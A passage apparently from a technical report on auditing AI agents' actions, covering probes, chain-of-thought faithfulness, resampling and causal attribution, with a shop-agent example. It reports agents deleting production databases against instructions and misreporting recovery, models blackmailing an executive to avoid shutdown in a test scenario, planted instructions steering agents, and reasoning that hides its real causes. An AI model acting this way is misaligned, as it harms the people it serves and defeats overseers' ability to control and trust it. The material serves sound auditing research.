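The most common tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to answer one question. To build one for the shop, an engineer would run the agent on many order lists, some newest first and some oldest first, and save the activations from one layer as a vector **h** for each run. Training then finds a vector of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **h** + *b* is positive for one kind of order list and negative for the other. The probe classifies a new order list by the sign of this sum. Finally, the engineer would measure the probe's error rate on order lists not used in training.

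If the probe works, it shows that the activations contain information about the sort order, but not that the agent used that information when it chose an order. The engineer also has to know what to probe for, and in a real audit someone might think of the sort order only after finding the mistake by other means.

### When an agent has the information but doesn't act on it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used probes to distinguish what an agent's activations contain from what it does. The agent, an open-weight OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal in a small grid of walls and open cells. At each step the model saw the whole grid, wrote some reasoning and chose one of four directions. The study covers 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions.

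The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open, and a more complex probe to tell where it was. They tested all the probes on situations left out of training.

| What the probe had to tell | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent had the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100% | 88.6% |
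| The agent's exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's cell to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Just before the agent acted, the probes wrongly answered roughly one in ten yes-or-no questions about a grid that the model could see in full. An auditor can probably expect more errors in a messy real task.

The belief-action gap is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action, given the probabilities that probes decode from its activations. Suppose the probes give a 90% probability that the agent is next to the key. Moving towards the key is worth 1 if the agent is there and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.9. If the agent makes another move with an expected value of 0.2, the gap is 0.7.

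Okcu and colleagues compared the agent's normal choices with those it made when forced to act without reasoning. With reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes' picture of the grid became less precise. Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's actions closer to the information it had. In three failures that the researchers examined separately, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

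The size of the gap depends on how much the agent values each position, which the researchers had to infer from its moves. Their model of these values predicted the agent's choices in new situations only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. The gap is therefore better evidence that information and action can diverge than of how much they diverge.

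The study also measured when the agent settled on a move, by stopping the reasoning at many points and forcing a choice. In half of the decisions, the preferred move had stopped changing before the middle of the text. When the reasoning stated the choice explicitly, the preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. The sentence announcing a decision can therefore come well after the agent settled on it, which is the point an auditor most wants to find.

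Changing the text had a strong effect on the choice. Adding a sentence saying that the agent's second-favourite move was correct made the agent switch to it every time if its confidence in its first choice was below 70%. Above 95% confidence, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Targeted changes to the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

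Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the weak result may be due to the particular edits they tried. It is still a warning for auditors, because activations at the same place in the reasoning predicted well how firmly the agent preferred its move, but editing them gave little control over the move. If a probe showed that the shop's agent had registered the correct sort order, the shop would have some reason to look beyond the layout of the list, but not proof that the agent had failed to use that information.

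### Turning activations into words

Other methods produce text instead of a yes or no. Some convert the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would most likely write next if it stopped computing there. This can reveal a conclusion the model has reached but not yet written. More recent methods train a second language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences.

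An auditor could ask such a model open questions, such as why the agent picked order 5347, without training a new probe for each idea. But its answer can be convincing and false, especially when the question suggests an explanation. A probe's error rate is easier to measure because its answers are either right or wrong. Before relying on a written description, an auditor would need to test the model on cases with known answers and measure how often it gives a false one.

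### Storing activations or recomputing them

Keeping all of a run's activations takes far more space than keeping its text. Take a large model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 values per layer for each token and uses two bytes for each value:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

For the shop's million-token run, that comes to 1.3 TB, nearly 300,000 times the size of the text, which is 4.5 MB. A year of nightly runs would fill almost 480 TB. A looped model would need more storage, because each extra loop produces another set of values.

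An operator that runs its own model could save the activations from a single layer, which would reduce the total to about 16 GB per run. It could also run a few probes during the run and save only their results, which would take about 2 MB per probe. Either way, it would have to decide in advance what to look for.

Recomputing the activations later is usually cheaper than storing them. The same weights and tokens produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Because the text already exists, the model can process it in large batches, much faster than it wrote it. To examine step 30, an auditor would run only the first 75,000 tokens or so through the model and save about 3.3 GB of activations for that step's 2,500 tokens.

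This requires the exact tokens the model read, including the raw reasoning, and the exact version of its weights. An operator of an open-weight model can keep both. With a closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the shop has neither the weights nor the readable reasoning. Only the provider could do this, and only while it still had that version of the model and either the reasoning text or a key to decrypt it.

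## Does the written reasoning explain the action?

Suppose the shop's auditor obtains the agent's full reasoning from step 30, and it reads "her first order is the top row, so cancel 5347". This explains the action only if the model chose the order that way. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the action.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness down into four requirements: each written step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the text discloses every important cause, and the reasoning is sound. They don't insist on soundness, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. The sentence about the top row would therefore be faithful if the agent did pick the order that way, even though it picked the wrong order.

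Some work on agents uses "unfaithful" differently. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step unfaithful if the information available to the agent doesn't support it. The sentence is unfaithful by that definition, because nothing in the list showed that the top row was the oldest order. They are concerned that agents store unsupported conclusions and build on them, as the shop's agent did with its note.

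### Plausible, influential or true

People easily confuse three claims about a piece of reasoning:

| Claim about the sentence at step 30 | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It is plausible | It makes sense to a reader |
| It influenced the action | Changing the sentence changes which order the agent cancels |
| It states the real reason | The agent chose 5347 because it was in the top row, and the sentence omits no important cause |

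Text can influence an action without stating the real reason. If another email had contained a planted instruction to cancel 5347, the agent might have followed it but written "her first order is 5347". The number would still have reached step 400 through the agent's note, and changing it to 5182 along the way would probably have made the agent cancel the lamp. The sentence would have determined which order the agent cancelled, but an auditor who accepted it as the reason would look for a misreading and miss the attack.

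Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured this kind of influence in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and used a model to select the resulting reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then removed the hint from the question but kept the selected reasoning. With the professor hint, this reasoning alone made three small models more likely to give the hinted answer. However, the model that checked for mentions of the hint missed about two-thirds of them, so some of the selected reasoning may have mentioned it.

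### Early tests with planted hints

From 2023 to 2025, researchers often tested faithfulness by planting a hint that changed a model's answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues always put the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another 2025 study found a rate of 59% for R1, so the result depends partly on the test.

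Such tests cover only causes that the researchers planted. They also work less well on newer models because, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out, these models are less easily swayed by hints. Multiple-choice questions also poorly represent the tasks of an agent whose surroundings change while it works.

### Swapping an agent's reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents running on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agents had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. They learned at the start which files were locked. During the run, a background process switched some files between locked and unlocked. It announced which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked.

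For the main test, the researchers made two copies of a saved run that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. The file's lock status stayed the same throughout each run. They had the model write reasoning for each copy, then gave the agent with the locked file the reasoning written for the copy with the unlocked file.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-8B moved the file | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file |
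|---|---|---|
| Locked file, its own reasoning | 0 of 114 pairs | 0 of 104 pairs |
| Locked file, reasoning written for the unlocked file | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
| Unlocked file, its own reasoning | 45 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

The last row is the right comparison because the agent often did something else at that step even when it was free to move the file. The swapped reasoning had almost its full effect even though the agent's input still listed the file as locked. When the history changed but the reasoning stayed the same, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

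The agents seem to have followed the plan in the reasoning more than the individual facts. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair. So an auditor who finds a false statement in the reasoning can't assume it caused the action, even if the reasoning as a whole did.

The content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. In a separate test, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file without reasoning broke the lock rule, as did 40% of Qwen3.5-9B's. The models' own reasoning reduced these rates to 6% and 4%. A row of dots of the same length made almost no difference, and a correct table of every file's status reduced the rates only to 32% and 16%.

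The study also tested old notes, which matter in long runs. In one set of cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. Fresh reasoning made both models respond better to the event, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases.

The swap result had one clear exception. If a file's lock had switched once since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in only 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 when it used its own reasoning. Both models are small and come from the same developer. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning can steer an agent's action, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the plan it wrote down.

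### From reasoning to decision

An agent can also state its reasoning openly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied this in simulated poker games, where software can calculate a reasonable move for comparison. The agents had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot, a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was lower than the cost, raise if it exceeded the cost by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

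In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the cost at 0.167. Its own rule required a raise because 0.42 was above the threshold of 0.217. Instead, it decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength", and then called.

The agents nearly always carried out the decision they stated. When they had to state it on a separate line, their action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program searched the free text for the decision, the measured contradiction rate rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, because the reasoning often mentioned several possible moves and the program frequently picked the wrong one. An auditor who searches transcripts for contradictions by keyword could make the same mistake.

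Wang classified 653 of Haiku's departures from the calculated move. About 38% involved a bad estimate, 33% contradicted the agent's own rule, and the rest were close calls. Almost all of the contradictions were more cautious than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, only 8% of departures contradicted the rule.

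An auditor who checked only whether an agent did what it had decided to do would miss these errors.

### Asking the agent afterwards

The shop could also ask the agent why it cancelled the pushchair. The harness would add the question to the end of the conversation, and the model would write a new answer based on the text in its input. The model has no stored memory of making the decision, and compaction has already removed the order list from its input, so any account it gave of the choice at step 30 would be a reconstruction. Some systems remove even more, such as the standard chat format for the Qwen models that Mouseli and Moayedi used, which deletes earlier reasoning from the input at every turn.

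If the full text is still available, the model processes it again and recreates much of the original computation. It might therefore be able to report something about that computation that an outsider couldn't work out from the text, which researchers call privileged access. But it may also just describe how such a task is usually done. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a remembered table of approximate sums with ordinary addition, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

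According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, the evidence for privileged access is mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed to know its own temperature setting but was judging the style of the text it had written, which a different model could do just as well. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple classifier that saw only a representation of the input matched the models' reports about themselves.

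Training may help models explain themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own workings better than other models could, but often lacked this ability before training. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues successfully trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour, but training them to explain that behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

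### Two confessions

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries returned nothing and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

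An investigator could check the commands, the empty results and the instruction against a good log, but no log could confirm that the agent panicked. The model may have used that word because people often describe their own accidents that way.

The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but in a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". This shows that a frank, self-critical account can be wrong even about something easy to check. It doesn't prove that the story about panicking was false, because the mistake was about the database and not the agent's motives. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which made sense whatever the agent's reasons had been.

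In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS with a single call to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its headline from the agent's confession. An investigator could compare that sentence with the agent's instructions, but couldn't learn from it why the agent broke them.

### How useful a model's own explanation can be

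Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

(*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

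For example, an increase from 70% to 79% is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have a little privileged access to their own workings.

However, for the models the researchers examined in detail, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The study used short questions, and the models sometimes wrote the explanation before the answer, so explanations may be less reliable than these results suggest when an agent is questioned at the end of a long run.

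An explanation can still be useful without being faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people should also judge explanations by whether they support sensible action. If the shop's agent attributed its error to the order of the list, an engineer could check the list and fix its layout, even if that wasn't the cause.

### Explanation or evidence

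In a paper first released in July 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour unless someone verifies it by other means. To find out how often researchers rely on it anyway, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

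Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving out a cause isn't the same as giving a false one. A short text has to omit most of what happens inside a model. When they generated 16 answers per question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one small model. The chance stayed below 50% for two other models and barely rose for less conspicuous hints. Even the 90% is doubtful, because only 36% of the mentions reported by the model that judged the texts were correct.

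The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they support using chains of thought for monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, and they also recommend combining it with other tests. The two sides still disagree about what it shows when the written reasoning leaves out a cause. Either way, the omission is serious for an auditor, because an incomplete account can hide a planted instruction just as a false account can.

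Barez and colleagues consider the objection that people also rationalise their decisions. They answer that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. In an audit, a good log can supply the evidence needed to check the chain of thought.

The best argument for relying on the reasoning applies to tasks that a model can't do without it. If the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of difficult tasks, but point out that some models also improve when they can write meaningless filler. Needing more tokens therefore doesn't prove that the words matter. In Mouseli and Moayedi's task the words did matter, since the models' own reasoning helped and filler didn't.

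This argument hardly applies to step 30, because a current model can make that choice without writing anything down. The written reasoning would deserve more weight at a step where the agent had to reconcile several orders, refunds and delivery dates. The sentence about the top row is still valuable, because the auditor can use it to decide to check the order list.

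## How can one test what caused an action?

In the shop's run, the number 5347 passed from the order list to the agent's note, then to the summary and into the cancellation call. This path is the number's provenance, which shows where in the record the basis of the action lies but not what caused the action. To find a cause, an auditor has to know what change would have led the agent to cancel a different order, or none, and the transcript contains only the run that took place.

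The step where information originated may not be the step that caused an action. The second agent only received the number, at step 260, but if it had answered that the parcel had already left, the shop's agent probably wouldn't have cancelled anything. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in agents that search in several stages. The researchers deleted one document from a list of ten search results and let the agent continue. How useful a document looked on its own didn't predict how much difference it made to the search.

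Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about what caused an agent's behaviour needs an experiment. The investigator restores the run to an earlier point, changes only the part of the history in question and lets the same agent continue. A person or model can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it just by reading the finished transcript.

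### Resampling one sentence

Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point many times to see how often the outcome changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to measure how much a single sentence of reasoning matters. They worked with a 14-billion-weight open model and ten hard maths problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. To test a sentence *S*, they did the following:

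1. They kept all the text before *S*, removed *S* and everything after it, and had the model continue 100 times.
2. They put *S* back and had the model continue 100 times from the end of that sentence.
3. From the reruns without *S*, they set aside those in which the model had replaced it with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. They compared the final answers in the remaining reruns with those in the reruns that included *S*.

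The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance(*S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) × ln( *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) )

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of reruns without *S* that end in outcome *a*, *q*(*a*) is the share with *S*, and the sum covers all outcomes. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

Suppose the shop's auditor tests the sentence "her first order is the top row" from step 30 by rerunning the agent 100 times without it. In this invented example, the agent soon writes another version of the sentence in 40 of the reruns.

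| Outcome | 100 reruns with the sentence | 100 reruns without it | The 60 reruns with a different sentence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the pushchair | 96 | 53 | 15 (25%) |
| Cancels the lamp | 3 | 41 | 39 (65%) |
| Asks the customer | 1 | 6 | 6 (10%) |

Using the last column for *p*, the importance is

0.25 × ln(0.25/0.96) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.03) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 1.89

With all 100 reruns it would be only 0.86, because many of them put the same idea back.

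An auditor can't tell from a divergence of 1.89 which outcome the sentence made more likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) add in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the divergence can also rise when probability shifts between outcomes nobody is asking about, which in this example are cancelling the lamp and asking the customer. They prefer to measure the change in the probability of one outcome. In the example, the chance of cancelling the pushchair is 53% just before the sentence and 96% just after it, a rise of 43 percentage points. This measure is also easier to explain to the customer.

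Earlier researchers had used a test that needs less computation, in which they interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was likely to give the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answers didn't show this rise, because the model had to answer before doing the conversion. Across all the problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than those that recalled facts or did arithmetic.

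### When a deleted idea comes back

After a sentence is removed, the model may still write the same thing later. The shop's agent might begin a rerun by looking up the pushchair's delivery status, then write three sentences later that the top row must be her first order. The rerun passes the filter because the replacement sentence is different, but the idea's return makes the original sentence look less important than it is.

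When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the same idea can reappear later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore remove the idea repeatedly. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. They recalculate its importance using only reruns in which the idea never returned.

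Macar and colleagues applied this method to a well-known test scenario in which a model handles a company's email. The model reads that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The team collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and ran 100 continuations for every sentence.

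Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a shift of three percentage points from an even split between two outcomes gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The simpler measure, which ignores ideas that return, rated all kinds of sentences about equally.

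An investigator reading one of these transcripts would probably have named survival as the motive. Removing the stated motive hardly changes what the models do, but this doesn't show that they have no such motive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and point out that something inside a model could affect what it does without appearing in its text. The scenario, including the news of the shutdown, also stayed in the input throughout.

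### Why handwritten edits mislead

A simpler test would be to write a new sentence into the reasoning and see whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues tried this in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some of the sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model in another context. Most had little effect on the outcome.

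The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and chose one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten ones, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The likely reason is that a sentence the model didn't write doesn't fit its reasoning, so the model ignores or corrects it. In the blackmail scenario, the model showed no reaction to 24.5% of handwritten sentences in the text just after the insertion, compared with 11.4% of its own.

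If the shop's auditor typed "I should check the dates" into step 30 and the agent still chose the pushchair, that would be only weak evidence that checking the dates wouldn't have helped. Handwritten edits can work, though. In maths problems, the model ignored them 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for its own sentences.

### Resampling whole steps

In an agent run, the natural unit to test is often a step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The call to the refund tool only carries out the earlier decision. Shah's software holds fixed the steps before a chosen one, has the model redo that step and everything after it, and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs.

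This can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose step 12 of the shop's run dealt with an unrelated complaint. The agent cancels the pushchair in 53% of reruns from step 30, and in the same share of reruns from step 12, because those also rerun step 30. Compared with the original run, both steps seem to have an effect of 47 percentage points. Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step at which a rerun still reliably changes the outcome. Comparing reruns from just before and just after each step also works here, because the chance of cancellation is 53% both before and after step 12.

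*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proposes reusing the original run's random draws for all later steps, so that only the step being tested varies. With this method, steps with no influence scored exactly zero in a simulated four-step chain with known causes. But the decisive step also scored zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out.

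Shah's rule and Mahale's measure picked different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule picked the tool call at which the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure usually picked the retrieval that call depended on. Mahale considers both answers defensible, so an auditor who names "the cause" should say which of the two they mean.

Resampling also can't measure the effect of a step at which the model always does the same thing. By step 400, the summary includes an instruction to cancel 5347, so the agent might cancel it in every rerun. The measured effect would then be zero, but only because no rerun produced an alternative. The auditor would have to impose one, for example by changing the number in the summary.

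Two steps can also cause an outcome together. Suppose that keeping the order list in the summary at step 140 would have let the agent notice its misreading from step 30. Correcting either step would then have prevented the cancellation, so testing each step separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah's software can instead estimate each step's Shapley value, which averages the step's effect over many combinations of fixed and resampled steps but requires many more reruns. In a simulation with two equally responsible steps, the values were 0.44 and 0.45.

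Testing a corrected step also requires a control, because an agent may do better on a second attempt by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a proposed correction by restoring a failed run to an earlier state, replacing one action and letting the same agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the correction. If the shop's agent cancelled the right order in 80% of reruns with the correction and 20% with its original action, the estimated effect of the correction would be 60 percentage points.

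### What resampling costs

At 25 tokens per sentence, the shop's million-token trail contains about 40,000 sentences. The reruns that start after one sentence also serve as the reruns without the next, so 100 per sentence are enough. That makes four million continuations. They start at points spread evenly over the run, so on average each has another 500,000 tokens to go:

40,000 × 100 × 500,000 = 2,000,000,000,000

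This is two trillion tokens, or two million times the length of the run being investigated. In *Thought Anchors*, the average piece of reasoning had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so the same calculation gives about 30 million tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the run's length, because a run ten times as long has ten times as many sentences and each continuation is ten times as long.

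Testing only the agent's own reasoning would help less than one might expect. If it makes up about 235,000 of the million tokens, the total is still around 470 billion. Macar and colleagues name computing cost as the main limitation of their method. An auditor can save far more by testing fewer points:

| What the auditor resamples | Continuations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence, 100 times | 4,000,000 | 2 trillion |
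| Every step, 100 times | 40,000 | 20 billion |
| Ten decision points, 100 times each | 1,000 | 500 million |
| Ten decision points, 20 times each | 200 | 100 million |
| Step 30, 100 times, stopping at the end of the step | 100 | 250,000 |

Using fewer reruns makes the estimate less precise. With 100 reruns, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 20 reruns it is about 22. Stopping a rerun at the end of step 30 shows which order the agent chooses there, but not whether it would have corrected a wrong choice later.

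Deciding which points to test is harder. Du and colleagues resampled maths reasoning 50 times at every step and found that only about 2% of a small model's steps clearly changed its chance of reaching its answer. These steps are difficult to identify from the text. In one example, two sentences in which a model wondered whether it had made an error looked equally important, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. The best AI judge they tested without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

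If the outcome changes in one jump, the auditor can find the step responsible by repeatedly halving the range to search. In a 400-step run, the auditor would first resample from step 200. If the agent nearly always cancels the pushchair from there, the jump came earlier, and the auditor would test step 100 next. About nine tests would narrow the 400 steps down to one. But some decisions build up slowly, and then there may be no single sentence to find. When Du and colleagues let a small model reason at length, it arrived at wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Macar and colleagues found that a planted hint usually shifted a model's answer little by little over the whole reasoning.

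### The original model and a restorable environment

An auditor must resample from the model that made the decision, because another model may choose differently given the same text. With an open-weight model, the auditor can restart the reasoning after any sentence. With a closed model, whose reasoning is encrypted, the auditor can only repeat whole steps, and only while the provider offers that version of the model.

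A rerun also needs working tools. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real ones with side effects. Rerunning the shop's agent on the live order system would cancel more orders. Replaying logged tool results avoids this, but it works only until the agent asks for something it didn't request in the original run, such as the lamp's order date. The shop would then need a copy of its database as it stood that night.

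*AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that saves the agent's context and the state of its environment together, so that both can be restored to the same point. It works only if the software controls the environment. According to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which covers software engineering agents, one case in which copying an environment fails is when operations depend on a network. Stored web responses and a fixed copy of software packages reduce the problem.

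A restored copy can behave differently from the original even when it looks perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and had a fixed program choose the actions. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Yet the saved states had matching hashes, and five restored copies of each state always matched one another. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, the restored runs matched the original in all 24 states.

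An auditor should therefore first restore the run without edits and compare it with the original. Checking only the end result isn't enough, because the final grade stayed the same in all of these tests. Hosted models also vary between runs, so the auditor usually has to compare many reruns rather than expect two outputs to match.

### Removing text instead of rerunning the agent

A cheaper family of methods never lets the agent continue. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, show the model its history one piece at a time and calculate how probable the recorded action is after each piece. The score for piece *i* is

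gain(*i*) = ln *p*(action | pieces 1 to *i*) − ln *p*(action | pieces 1 to *i* − 1)

If the note at step 30 raised the probability of "cancel 5347" from 2% to 60%, its gain would be ln(60/2), or about 3.4. The researchers delete one sentence at a time from the highest-scoring pieces and measure how far the action's probability falls. They also measure how probable the action is given that sentence alone. In one example, a customer asked only about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund. The method pointed to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

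This requires access to the model's probabilities, and the researchers tried it on only eight runs, which they constructed themselves. Mahale rejects deletion because it gives the model an input unlike anything it would normally receive. Also, if the order number appears in both the note and the summary, deleting one may change nothing because the model can read the other. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that can combine the results of several removals, which may help with such duplicates.

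Removal and resampling can give different results. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked their model from using one earlier sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. These effects had an average correlation of 0.20 with their resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but an auditor still couldn't substitute one method for the other.

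### Tracing one aspect of an action

An action can have several bases. In the shop's cancellation, the order number came from the list and the permission to cancel came from the shop's instructions. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a question about one aspect of the action. The answer consists of a source, where the relevant basis first appears, and the intermediate evidence that carries it forward. For "Where did 5347 come from?", the source would be the order list, and the intermediate evidence would include the agent's note and the summary.

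Their system uses a small substitute model, so it doesn't need the model that acted. It gives the substitute the history and prompts it to choose between the recorded action and an alternative without the detail in question. In the shop example, the alternative would be to act without committing to order 5347. The system subtracts the substitute's score for the alternative from its score for the recorded action, repeats this with the options in reverse order, and averages the two results.

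It then calculates the gradient of this difference, which shows how strongly a small change to each token of the history would affect it. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token at once. Deleting each piece of history separately took 41 passes on average in their tests. The gradient also picks out text that has nothing to do with the question, so the system weights each token by its similarity to the question:

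weight = sensitivity × exp(similarity / τ)

The constant τ controls how much the similarity counts. For each step, the system adds up the weights and divides the sum by the square root of the number of tokens, which reduces the advantage of long steps. Three substitute models, each with two to three billion parameters, rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, a slightly larger model chooses among their leading candidates.

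To test the system, Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about agent runs in simulated customer service and other office tasks. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because more than one source was plausible, then agreed on a single source for each. The main comparison uses 1,041 questions that were not used to tune the system.

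| What the question asks for | Correct source, Liu and colleagues' system | Correct source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule behind an action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How an earlier failure led to an action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where a value in the action came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the large commercial models tested, though Anthropic has since released stronger ones. The system's overall lead over Sonnet is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% for the system and 57.3% to 63.6% for Sonnet). The system was faster, at 7.4 seconds per question compared with 14.1.

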